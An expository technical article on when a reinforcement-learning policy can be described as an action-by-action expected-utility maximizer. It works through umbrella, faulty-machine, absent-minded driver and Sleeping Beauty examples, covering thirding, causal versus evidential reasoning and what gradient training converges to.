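# When a trained policy can be redescribed as an agent that maximizes expected utility action by action

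## Two ways to choose: a whole policy or one action at a time

Reinforcement learning methods train a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a number called the reward records how well things went, and a learning algorithm changes the machine's policy so that later attempts get more reward. The policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation or history of observations. Training scores this rule as a whole, by how well it does on average.

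Training selects a whole policy, but people tend to describe the trained system in terms of goals and beliefs. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do and what it thought the date was, then uses the answers to predict its next step. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers it more and more useful for AI agents. Decision theory makes the description exact. The agent assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes, and at each moment it takes the action with the highest expected utility. A policy trained as a whole may not fit this description, and sometimes it fits only if the agent's probabilities are wrong.

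### An umbrella and a forecast

The textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions* has an example small enough to work through by hand. A person about to leave the house has two actions, taking an umbrella or leaving it. The state is the condition of the world that matters for the choice, here rain or no rain. The person cannot see the state, only an observation, which is a weather forecast of sunny, cloudy or rainy. It rains on 30% of days. On wet days the forecast is rainy 60% of the time, cloudy 25% and sunny 15%. On dry days it is rainy 10% of the time, cloudy 20% and sunny 70%.

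Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. A dry day without the umbrella has a utility of 100, rain with it 70, a dry day carrying it 20, and rain without it 0. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In longer problems, an outcome is a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. In reinforcement learning, a trajectory's utility is usually the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards counting for less, as OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* explains.

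The percentages above make up a world model, a set of probabilities for states and for the results of actions. In Levine's version, one part describes which observations go with which states, and another describes how actions change the state. A world model can be false, as in Levine's example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address. The drone will leave the pizza on the highway even though its goal is friendly.

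### Scoring the whole policy

With three forecasts and two actions there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, leaving aside those that randomize. The policy-level score of a policy π is the expected utility of following π from the start:

J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) U(τ)

The sum runs over every trajectory τ, where U(τ) is the trajectory's utility and P(τ | π) is its probability when the agent follows π. Under the policy "carry the umbrella only when the forecast is cloudy", dry days contribute 49 when the forecast is sunny (0.7 × 0.7 × 100), 2.8 when it is cloudy (0.7 × 0.2 × 20), and 7 when it is rainy (0.7 × 0.1 × 100). Wet days with a cloudy forecast contribute 5.25 (0.3 × 0.25 × 70). The remaining wet days contribute nothing, because the person gets soaked. The total is 64.05.

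Repeating the sum for the other seven policies shows that "carry it only when the forecast is rainy" scores highest, with 77. Never carrying it scores 70 and always carrying it scores 35. The policy that scores 77 is ex ante optimal, meaning it is best by a score that one can calculate before any forecast arrives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, points out that choosing a policy this way already maximizes expected utility. It differs from choosing one action at a time because the options are whole policies.

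### Choosing one action

Now suppose the forecast is in and the person has only today's choice to make. The action-level rule is: after observation o, choose the action a that maximizes

Σ_s P(s | o) Q(s, a)

P(s | o), the probability of state s given observation o, follows from the world model by Bayes's rule. The forecast is rainy and it rains on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of all days, while the forecast is rainy and it stays dry on 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, so the chance of rain after a rainy forecast is 18/25, or 72%. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected utility of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The umbrella problem has only one decision, so its Q-values are the four utilities.

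| Forecast | Share of days | Chance of rain | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 53.5% | 8.4% | 24.2 | 91.6 |
| Cloudy | 21.5% | 34.9% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Rainy | 25% | 72% | 56 | 28 |

Leaving the umbrella is better in the first two rows, and taking it is better in the last. This matches the policy with the highest J. With these utilities, taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 8/15, about 53%. The two methods can disagree, for example when the agent forgets what it has seen.

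When there are several decisions, the words "from then on" in the definition of Q matter because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. *Sequential Decisions* gives a second example, in which a person first decides whether to check for smoke, at a cost of 20, and then whether to call the fire department, at a cost of 200. Not calling when there is a fire costs 5,000. Suppose there is a fire and it is giving off smoke. If the person's policy is to call exactly when they see smoke, checking has a Q-value of −220 and not checking has a Q-value of −5,000. If their policy is never to call, checking has a Q-value of −5,020 and not checking still has −5,000. So an action-level description of a policy has to say what the agent expects itself to do later, and the natural assumption is that it expects to keep following that policy. The state s must also include whatever the agent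 carries forward in memory, since its later actions can depend on it.

### What training leaves behind

Training optimizes J. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the learning algorithm runs the current policy many times, adds up the reward of each run, and shifts the network's parameters so that actions in high-reward runs become more likely and actions in low-reward runs become less likely. Stanford course slides (2026) present this as imitation of the system's own past actions, weighted by reward. The procedure doesn't require the trained system to compute P(s | o), a Q-value, or a maximum. For example, a lookup table with three entries (sunny: leave, cloudy: leave, rainy: take) scores the full 77 without storing a probability of rain. If the trained system does pursue something, the procedure doesn't guarantee that it pursues reward. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*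 (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever tendencies produced the rewarded actions, and that selecting for reward doesn't ensure a system that seeks reward, just as evolution didn't ensure animals that care about spreading their genes.

To redescribe a policy as an expected-utility maximizer is therefore to claim only that the system behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. Internally, it may or may not choose actions by searching for good ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that must handle a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorizing one for each case. The objective of that search has to agree with the training objective only on the training data.

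Something like planning did appear in at least one well-studied network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by a method with no built-in model of the game. They found 59 channels in its internal state that stored future moves, and weights that encoded how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. Wiping the stored contents of those channels reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The network's behaviour had only hinted at planning, in that it solves more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move, and the researchers had to examine its internals to see how it formed plans. One puzzle-playing network is also weak evidence about other systems, and the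 lookup table behaves like a perfect maximizer without planning at all.

### The description that fits everything

If the claim is only about behaviour, any policy can be redescribed as maximizing expected utility action by action. One utility function that works assigns 1 to every complete history in which each action is one the policy would take, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum, and any departure gives 0, so each action the policy takes is the best available, whatever the beliefs. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximizes a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

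This trivial description is correct, but it can't help anyone work out what the policy will do, because writing down the utility function requires already having the whole policy. Calling a system an expected-utility maximizer is meaningful only if there are limits on what its utilities and beliefs may be. Some people conclude that the phrase never means anything, which is hasty because such limits can be set.

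The policy that carries the umbrella only under a cloudy forecast shows how little it takes. Let utility depend on outcomes only, here the weather and whether the person has the umbrella. Let one table of utilities hold for every forecast. And tie beliefs to evidence: the person may have any view, even a badly mistaken one, about how often it rains, but must update it by Bayes's rule using the forecaster's real error rates. If p is the chance of rain, the expected advantage of taking the umbrella is

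p × (advantage when it rains) + (1 − p) × (advantage when it is dry)

which is a straight line in p. A cloudy forecast always puts p somewhere between its value after a sunny forecast and its value after a rainy one. A straight line cannot be above zero in the middle and below zero at both ends. So the policy has no description of this kind, except one in which the person is indifferent every time and might as well flip a coin. The opposite policy, taking the umbrella except when the forecast is cloudy, fails in the same way, while the other six all have descriptions with a definite preference in them. (Taking it only under a sunny forecast suits someone who wants a parasol.) A decent score is no protection here. The cloudy-only policy earns 64.05 and has no such description, while always taking the umbrella earns 35 and has plenty.

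Relaxing any one of the three limits makes it possible again to describe the person as maximizing expected utility action by action. The person might enjoy carrying an umbrella under a cloudy forecast, which makes utility depend on something besides the outcome. They might mind getting wet only on cloudy-forecast days, which requires different utility tables for different situations. Or they might treat a cloudy forecast as the surest sign of rain, despite the forecaster's record. Axioms about preferences between gambles can also exclude cases. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that preferences violating these axioms have no expected-utility representation.

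A different kind of restriction requires a description to predict choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) bases a measure on this idea. It assumes that a system maximizes a given utility function with some degree of reliability, and scores the function by how well that assumption predicts the system's policy. By this measure, a policy that reliably does as badly as possible on a utility function is just as goal-directed as one that does as well as possible, because both are equally predictable from the function. The test is informative only if the choices are new, because the trivial utility function perfectly predicts the policy it was copied from.

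### Existence, uniqueness, prediction

Given limits of this kind, we can ask whether an action-level description of a trained policy exists, whether it is the only one, and whether it predicts what the system will do in situations that training did not cover. A yes to one of these questions settles less about the others than one might expect.

Even for the best policy, it can be hard to show that a description as action-by-action expected utility maximization exists. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study problems in which something in the environment predicts or resembles the agent, so that the policy matters in ways that no single act does. They look for beliefs under which an agent that chooses the best act in the moment would still follow the ex ante optimal policy.

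Usually, more than one combination of beliefs and utilities fits the same policy. Suppose training stops a little short and produces a policy that takes the umbrella under both cloudy and rainy forecasts, with a score of 71.05. One description keeps the original utilities but distorts the person's belief, so that they think it rains on 60% of days when the true frequency in the training environment is 30%. The chance of rain is then 65% after a cloudy forecast, which is enough to justify the umbrella, and 24% after a sunny one, which is not. Another description keeps the true 30% but changes the utility of getting soaked from 0 to −100, so that taking the umbrella is the better choice once the chance of rain passes 32%. Both reproduce the policy exactly. Levine notes that, in general, the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a world model and a goal. *The behavioral selection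 model for predicting AI motivations* describes a similar situation in forecasts about advanced AI. Some people expect systems that want reward for its own sake, others expect a bundle of habits that depend on context, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal, but a system of any of these kinds could behave in the way that training favours.

The choice of description can matter a lot for prediction. Suppose the person gets a new instrument that they trust completely, and it reports a 40% chance of rain. Taking the umbrella is now worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40 on either description. If the person had been overestimating how often it rains, leaving the umbrella is worth 60, so they leave it. If they instead hate getting wet, leaving it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so they take it. No record of their choices under the old forecasts, however long, would have shown which of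 the two to expect.

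## When the two ways of choosing agree

In the umbrella problem, the policy with the highest average score also picks the best action under each forecast. The two methods must give the same answer in a wide class of problems, and the proof is short.

Take a machine that is faulty with probability 0.3. An alarm sounds in 80% of the cases where the machine is faulty and in 20% of the cases where it is sound. Running a sound machine earns 10, running a faulty one costs 20, and stopping earns 0. The operator hears the alarm or hears nothing, then decides whether to run the machine. That makes four policies:

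| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Never run | 0 |
| Always run | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Run only if there is no alarm | 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4 |
| Run only if there is an alarm | 0.14 × 10 − 0.24 × 20 = −3.4 |

The last two scores add up to the score of always running, because an operator who always runs the machine earns what the third policy earns on quiet days and what the fourth earns on days with an alarm.

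### Splitting the score by observation

The law of total expectation allows the same split in general. An overall average equals the average within each group, weighted by how common the group is. Grouping by observation gives

J(π) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_a π(a | o) Σ_s P(s | o) U(s, a)

Here P(o) is how often observation o occurs, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy then takes action a. The innermost sum is the expected utility of action a given observation o, which is what someone choosing one action at a time would calculate. The policy's probabilities for one observation appear in only one term of the outer sum. So a policy maximizes J by always taking an action with the highest expected utility given the observation, because this maximizes each term separately.

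The alarm sounds 38% of the time, and the machine is then faulty with probability 0.24/0.38, about 63%. Running it is worth −8.9 on average, so the operator should stop. With no alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.06/0.62, just under 10%, and running is worth 7.1 on average. Choosing by these posterior probabilities therefore leads to the same rule, "run only if there is no alarm". Multiplying each average by the probability of an alarm or no alarm, respectively, gives the −3.4 and 4.4 in the table.

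Conversely, if a policy takes a worse action at an observation that sometimes occurs, switching to the better one raises J by P(o) times the difference in expected utility. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives the general result for statistical decisions: a rule minimizes average loss if and only if it minimizes expected loss given the data, at almost every possible set of data. Because this argument uses the true frequencies as beliefs and the same utility as training, an ex ante optimal policy of this kind has an action-level description without distorted beliefs.

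Statisticians have argued about which side of this equivalence is more basic. Abraham Wald evaluated whole decision rules before seeing the data, using a criterion that contains no posterior. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) derives the agreement from Fubini's theorem, which allows the order of averaging to be changed. It also reports that Berger, who favoured choosing after seeing the data, called Wald's perspective "bizarre". The mathematics doesn't settle that dispute, but training follows Wald's approach in that it evaluates whole policies.

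### Several decisions in a row

Now suppose the agent makes several decisions and can see the state each time. Bellman's equation defines V*(s), the highest expected total reward available from state s onwards:

V*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The expression in brackets is the Q-value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

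Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* how to solve the equation backwards if the task has a last step. On the last step, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. This determines the value of each state at that step. The agent can then use those values to choose its action on the step before, and so on back to the start.

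Finding the values in a task without a fixed end takes a little algebra. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand cell. A step succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The middle cell is worth 0.976 and the left-hand cell 0.857. From the middle cell, moving right is worth 0.976 and moving left 0.792. To choose an action in the left-hand cell, the agent needs to know nothing about the middle cell except its value. In Garrido-Merchán's phrase, the maximization "decouples across states", just as the terms of J separate by observation.

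Working backwards takes far fewer comparisons than evaluating every policy. *Policies*, in the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, counts 1,024 policies for the fire example when the person may also hear a report before deciding whether to check. Working backwards takes ten comparisons, eight for whether to call and then two for whether to check, with one for each situation the person could be in.

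### When the state is hidden

Usually the agent sees only part of the state. Bellman's equation still applies if a belief state takes the place of the state. A belief state b gives each state a probability, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes's rule gives the new one:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

O(o | s′, a) is the probability of the observation if the new state is s′, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. It succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west. If it doesn't see the goal, the probabilities that it is in cells 1, 2 and 4 become 10%, 45% and 45%. After another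 attempt without seeing the goal, they are 10%, 16% and 74%.

The current belief state contains everything in the past that bears on the present state. Suppose our operator has the machine for two days, its condition doesn't change, the alarm gives an independent reading each morning, and the earnings stay unknown until the end. An alarm on one day and silence on the other, in either order, leave the chance of a fault at its initial 30%. The expected earnings from running the machine on Tuesday are then 1, and the operator should stop only after two alarms. Under this policy, Tuesday's expected earnings before either reading are 4.56, compared with 4.4 for an operator who will have forgotten Monday's reading.

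### The conditions behind the result

The proof used four conditions, and each can fail.

The policy must be free to set the action at each observation separately. A network too small to tell two observations apart doesn't have this freedom. Without it, making every term of J large may be impossible, and the best available policy may score less than the best actions would. *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) guarantees that these two scores are equal when the class of decision rules is decomposable, which roughly means that using one rule on some observations and another on the rest gives a rule that is also in the class. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) likewise treats the swap of averaging and optimizing as a property that a set of policies may or may not have.

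For the two ways of choosing to agree, the score must be linear in the probabilities of outcomes, so that doubling an outcome's probability doubles its contribution. Lim considers people who hold several priors and judge each rule by the prior that makes it look worst. The rule they choose in advance can prescribe actions that no longer look best to them after they see the data.

The policy must affect the world only through the actions it produces. The proof treated P(o) and P(s | o) as fixed, and the transition probabilities T as depending on the action taken but not on the policy that produced it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, note that Savage's theory of expected utility similarly requires a state to be a scenario that doesn't depend on the act. If someone predicts the policy and acts on the prediction, changing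 one entry in the policy can change the probabilities everywhere.

Finally, the agent must have perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein define this by listing, for each history, the situations the agent could distinguish and the actions it took in them. Recall is perfect if any two histories that the agent can't tell apart have the same list. Garrido-Merchán points out that whether an agent has perfect recall depends on its architecture. A transformer has it if its context window covers the whole episode, but not if the window is shorter. Without perfect recall, the agent's beliefs at one moment can depend on what its policy did at moments it has forgotten, in which case its choices at different moments are no longer independent.

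The result does not strictly require perfect recall. An operator who has forgotten Monday's reading earns less, but still does as well as possible on Tuesday by following Tuesday's alarm, because nothing done on Monday affects that choice. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) uses a weaker condition, "sufficient recall", which requires only that one can always find an optimal rule for a decision without knowing the rules used for earlier ones.

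### Kuhn's theorem

Recall also determines whether it matters when an agent randomizes. An agent using a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random at the start and follows it throughout. With a behavioural strategy, the agent randomizes separately at each decision, as a policy does in reinforcement learning. By Kuhn's 1953 theorem, as stated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability. Foo and Schipper add that Kuhn proved both directions, but most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient.

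Memory matters when an operator ignores the alarm and tosses a coin on Sunday night to decide whether to run the machine on both days or stop it on both. An operator who remembers Monday's action can reproduce this plan with a behavioural strategy, by tossing the coin on Monday and repeating that day's action on Tuesday. An operator who can't remember has to toss again on Tuesday, and half the time will run the machine on exactly one of the two days, which never happens under the original plan. The general method is to take all the plans that fit the remembered past and give each action the share of their total probability that belongs to plans choosing it.

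The theorem matters for training because some methods maintain a population of deterministic policies, while others adjust the action probabilities of a single network. Garrido-Merchán notes that, under perfect recall, optimizing a single policy loses nothing compared with optimizing a distribution over policies. Neither kind of randomizing beats the best deterministic plan, because a mixed strategy's score is an average of its plans' scores and can't exceed the largest of them. So if an optimal policy sometimes runs the machine and sometimes stops it after the same history, the two actions must be equally good there.

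### Observations the policy never meets

Even when all four conditions hold, J doesn't determine the whole policy. Suppose the machine also has a warning light that never came on in training. A policy now has to include an action for the light, so there are eight policies instead of four, in pairs with equal scores. Two of them tie at 4.4, one that runs the machine when the light is on and one that stops it. They tie because the formula for J multiplies whatever the policy does under the light by P(light) = 0.

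Beliefs don't break the tie, because Bayes's rule gives 0/0 for the chance of a fault when the light is on. Piccione and Rubinstein require beliefs to match the frequencies a strategy produces, but only in situations the strategy reaches with positive probability, so any value is allowed here. Running is the better action if the chance of a fault is below a third, and stopping is better if it is above. Both policies can therefore be described as maximizing expected utility action by action, with the same utilities and with accurate beliefs about everything that happened.

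Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, encounter the same gap. They prove that a policy's score depends only on its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. For almost any policy with memory, they construct one that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure. Their construction leaves the new policy's actions undetermined in states with zero occupancy. They call this unimportant because the agent will almost surely never visit those states. That is right for scores in the training environment, but the undetermined actions matter to someone who wants to know what the operator will do when the light comes on.

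When a policy makes several decisions, its response to an observation it never reaches can make a bad policy look sensible. Suppose there is no alarm, but the operator can pay 1 for an inspection that reveals the machine's true condition. A policy that never inspects and always runs the machine, and would run it even if an inspection found a fault, scores 1. Because the policy would ignore the result, an inspection would only waste the fee, so not inspecting is the best action available. Without an inspection, running is better than stopping. Every action the policy takes is therefore the best one under true beliefs, yet inspecting and running only sound machines would score 6.

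In problems with several steps, the best policy has an action-level description with true beliefs, but so do some policies that aren't the best. The mistake here is in how the policy would respond to a fault report that never arrives, where stopping would be better by 20. One remedy is to test the policy's actions at unvisited observations as well. Piccione and Rubinstein instead call a strategy time consistent if, at each situation the agent does reach, no different plan for the whole remainder would do better. They cite the well-known result that under perfect recall a strategy is time consistent if and only if it is optimal.

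Game theorists often deal with unvisited situations by assuming that players occasionally slip and make every possible move with some tiny probability. An operator who inspects by accident once in a thousand days will sometimes see a fault report, and stopping when that happens will raise J. Random exploration during training can have the same effect, but it can't make the warning light come on if none of the operator's actions do. If the light came on in one episode out of a million, a mistake that lowers utility by 20 would lower J by just 0.00002, so a policy could get that case wrong and still come extremely close to the highest possible J.

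## When the agent cannot tell where it is

Forgetting causes more trouble when an agent can't tell whether it has already faced its current decision. An operator who has forgotten Monday's reading doesn't have this problem if he still knows that today is Tuesday. Piccione and Rubinstein call the problem absentmindedness, and their example is a driver in a bar planning his way home. Home is off the highway's second exit and is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

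His policy is a single number, the probability p of continuing when he reaches an intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so

J(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting scores 0, always continuing scores 1, and tossing a fair coin at each intersection scores 1.25. The slope of J is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so continuing with probability 2/3 is ex ante optimal and scores 4/3.

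The driver can do better by randomizing than by following any deterministic policy, because a deterministic policy takes the same action at both intersections and so never leads home. Under perfect recall, randomizing never beats the best deterministic policy. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with showing that randomizing can beat it only when the agent is absentminded.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons software can end up in the same position as the driver. Copies of one agent may act without access to each other's information. Privacy rules may require a system to forget what it has seen. A developer may test an agent in a simulation that it can't distinguish from real use. In these cases, unlike with people, the designers know exactly what the agent forgets.

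### What the driver believes at an intersection

Suppose first that the driver has no way to randomize. His best plan is to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2. He has learned nothing he didn't expect and his tastes haven't changed, yet he now wants to abandon his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

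The driver's probabilities for being at the first or the second intersection are self-locating beliefs. One rule for setting them is generalized thirding, which makes each decision point's probability proportional to how often the policy is expected to reach it:

P(h | o, π) = P(h | π) / F(o)

Here o is the observation, h is one of the decision points that produce it, and P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h under policy π. F(o) is the sum of these probabilities over all such points. It equals the expected number of times o occurs, so it can be greater than 1. If the driver makes 300 trips with p = 2/3, he meets the first intersection 300 times and the second about 200 times. When he is at an intersection, he therefore believes it is the first with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5.

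He also needs a view about what his choice changes. Under causal decision theory, he counts only what his present action brings about, and assumes that he follows his usual policy at the other intersection. Under evidential decision theory, he treats his choice as evidence of what he does whenever he is in the same situation, so he evaluates it as if he made it at both intersections. (The best-known dispute between the two theories is over Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice.)

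Take the causal driver with p = 2/3. Exiting is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. Continuing is worth 1 at the second. At the first it is worth 2, because he will then exit with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3. With beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5,

exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to change what he does. A policy is ratifiable if the agent cannot do better by changing a single action while following the policy everywhere else. The optimal policy is ratifiable when the utilities are the true payoffs and the agent has a true model of the road.

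The value of 1.6 is higher than the 4/3 he expected at the bar. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) reports an observation by Grove and Halpern that, before leaving, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip, but at an intersection he would refuse the same offer. The values differ because thirding counts intersections, so a trip that passes through two of them counts twice, and only those trips pay anything. The 1.6 is useful for comparing actions but is wrong as a forecast of average earnings per trip.

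The evidential driver reaches a different answer from the same beliefs. If he considers continuing with probability q from now on, he calculates

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

At an intersection, the driver's expected payoff is highest at q = 1/3, so he rejects the optimal policy, p = 2/3. Changing the policy also changes his beliefs, and the two are consistent only at p = 4/9. He then assigns probability 9/13 to being at the first intersection, and the best q is again 4/9. This policy's expected payoff from the start of the drive is about 1.19. If the beliefs vary with q during the calculation, the best q is about 0.53, still short of 2/3.

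### Two combinations that work

The trouble comes from double counting, which is easier to see in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't remember earlier awakenings. When she wakes, "thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 and "halvers" give it 1/2.

Suppose she now chooses left or right at each awakening. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, right pays 2 if it landed tails, and the other combinations pay nothing. Always choosing left earns 2.5 on average, and always choosing right earns 2, because she collects the 2 twice if the coin landed tails. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) points out that an evidential thirder would choose right, even though it earns less on average, because she values left at 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 and right at 2/3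 × 2 × 2 = 2.67. She counts the second awakening twice, once in her beliefs and again by assuming that she chooses the same way both times.

Lowering the prize for left from 5 to 3 makes right the better policy and catches out the causal halver, who leaves out the second awakening altogether:

| Method | Left pays 5 | Left pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole experiment | left, 2.5 to 2 | right, 2 to 1.5 |
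| Causal, thirding | left, 1.67 to 1.33 | right, 1.33 to 1 |
| Evidential, thirding | right, 2.67 to 1.67 | right, 2.67 to 1 |
| Causal, halving | left, 2.5 to 1 | left, 1.5 to 1 |
| Evidential, halving | left, 2.5 to 2 | right, 2 to 1.5 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halver choose correctly in both columns. Betting arguments support the same pairings. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that a causal halver would accept at every awakening, each time winning 1.10 if the coin landed heads and losing 1 if it landed tails, for an average loss of 0.45 per experiment. Philosophers have also constructed a Dutch book against halvers, a set of bets that loses money however the coin lands. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halving, relies on Briggs's point that these bets work against a halver only if she is also a causal decision theorist.

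Her belief rule generalizes to one called generalized double halving, which gives each complete history its ordinary probability, conditional on the observation occurring at least once, and then splits that probability equally among the points in the history where the observation occurs. ("Double" refers to keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 even after learning that this is the first awakening.) The driver is certain to reach an intersection, so his probabilities for complete histories are the same as they were at the bar. If he reasons evidentially, he values continuing with probability q at 4q − 3q², which is J, so he chooses q = 2/3.

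Double halving does not work for a driver who uses causal decision theory. When p = 2/3, it assigns probability 2/3 to his being at the first intersection, so continuing has an expected payoff of 5/3 and exiting has one of 4/3. He would then always continue, instead of continuing with probability 2/3.

The evidential pairing needs one restriction, because *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that Beauty can again miss the best policy if her choice is also evidence about what she does in similar but distinguishable situations. Tewolde and colleagues exclude this by defining an evidential agent that changes its response to one observation and keeps all its other responses fixed.

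### Why thirding matches the slope of J

The 1.6 against 1.6 is an instance of a general result. Take any policy π and raise the probability of action a by a small amount ε wherever observation o occurs. The effect on J has a part for each decision point h: the probability of reaching h, times ε, times the value of taking a there and following π everywhere else. There are also episodes in which the extra probability changes the action at two or more points, but these contribute terms in ε² or higher powers, which vanish in the slope. Therefore

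∂J/∂π(a | o) = Σ_h P(h | π) Q(h, a) = F(o) × Σ_h P(h | o, π) Q(h, a)

The last sum is the expected utility of action a for a causal agent with thirding beliefs. The slope of J is that expected utility multiplied by F(o), and F(o) is the same for every action at o.

We can check this on the driver, for whom J = x² + 4xy, where x is the probability of continuing and y is the probability of exiting. The slope of J is 2x + 4y in x and 4x in y, and both equal 8/3 at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. Dividing 8/3 by the expected number of intersections, 5/3, gives 1.6.

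Raising one action's probability means lowering another's. Moving ε from action a to action b changes J by

ε × F(o) × (expected utility of b − expected utility of a)

plus terms in ε² and higher. If the policy sometimes takes a when b is better, a small enough move raises J, so the policy wasn't optimal. It follows that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, which Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997. If no such move raises J to first order, then the policy takes only the best actions at every observation it meets. Tewolde and colleagues use this to prove that ratifiable policies are exactly the stationary points of J. (Technically these are its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, which allow for the fact that probabilities can't go below 0 and must add up to 1.)

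This also explains how a causal agent can agree with a procedure that evaluates whole policies. The agent imagines changing one action once, while the procedure changes the policy everywhere the observation occurs. When the change to the policy is tiny, an episode so rarely contains two altered actions that this difference disappears, but with larger changes the agent and the procedure can disagree.

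A single agent always has a ratifiable policy, because it always has an optimal one. Games with several forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that even deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham extend the single-action test to several players and prove that the kinds of equilibrium they define always exist.

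### What gradient training finds

If gradient training converges, it stops at a policy that no small change can improve, as measured by J. If the action probabilities for each observation can also vary freely, that policy is ratifiable. It can therefore be described as maximizing expected utility action by action, with the true world model, the training utilities and thirding beliefs, even if it is far from the best policy. Many neural networks don't meet the condition on action probabilities, because their parameters affect the responses to many observations at once.

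Convergence is also only approximate in practice, which matters most for rare observations. The slope is the difference in expected utility multiplied by F(o), so a slope close to zero may mean that the actions are about equally good or that the observation hardly ever occurs, as with the operator's warning light. One of Tewolde and colleagues' results requires a lower limit on how often observations occur, because the approximation error can otherwise become very large.

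Finding the best policy is much harder than finding a ratifiable one. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given score, even when the agent has only one observation, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Gradient methods can find an approximately ratifiable policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. If the permitted error is exponentially small, finding one is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, and researchers don't expect an efficient method for that either.

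Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested this on 61 problems. In some, an agent is simulated to check its behaviour before deployment. In others, it searches a network for suitable candidates but forgets the unsuitable ones it has already examined. The rest are random. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on 28% of the problems. Ordinary gradient ascent converged on 72%, and an adaptive version called AMSGrad on 98%. Methods based on regret matching, which shift probability towards actions that would have done better so far, usually found policies at least as good, and often much faster.

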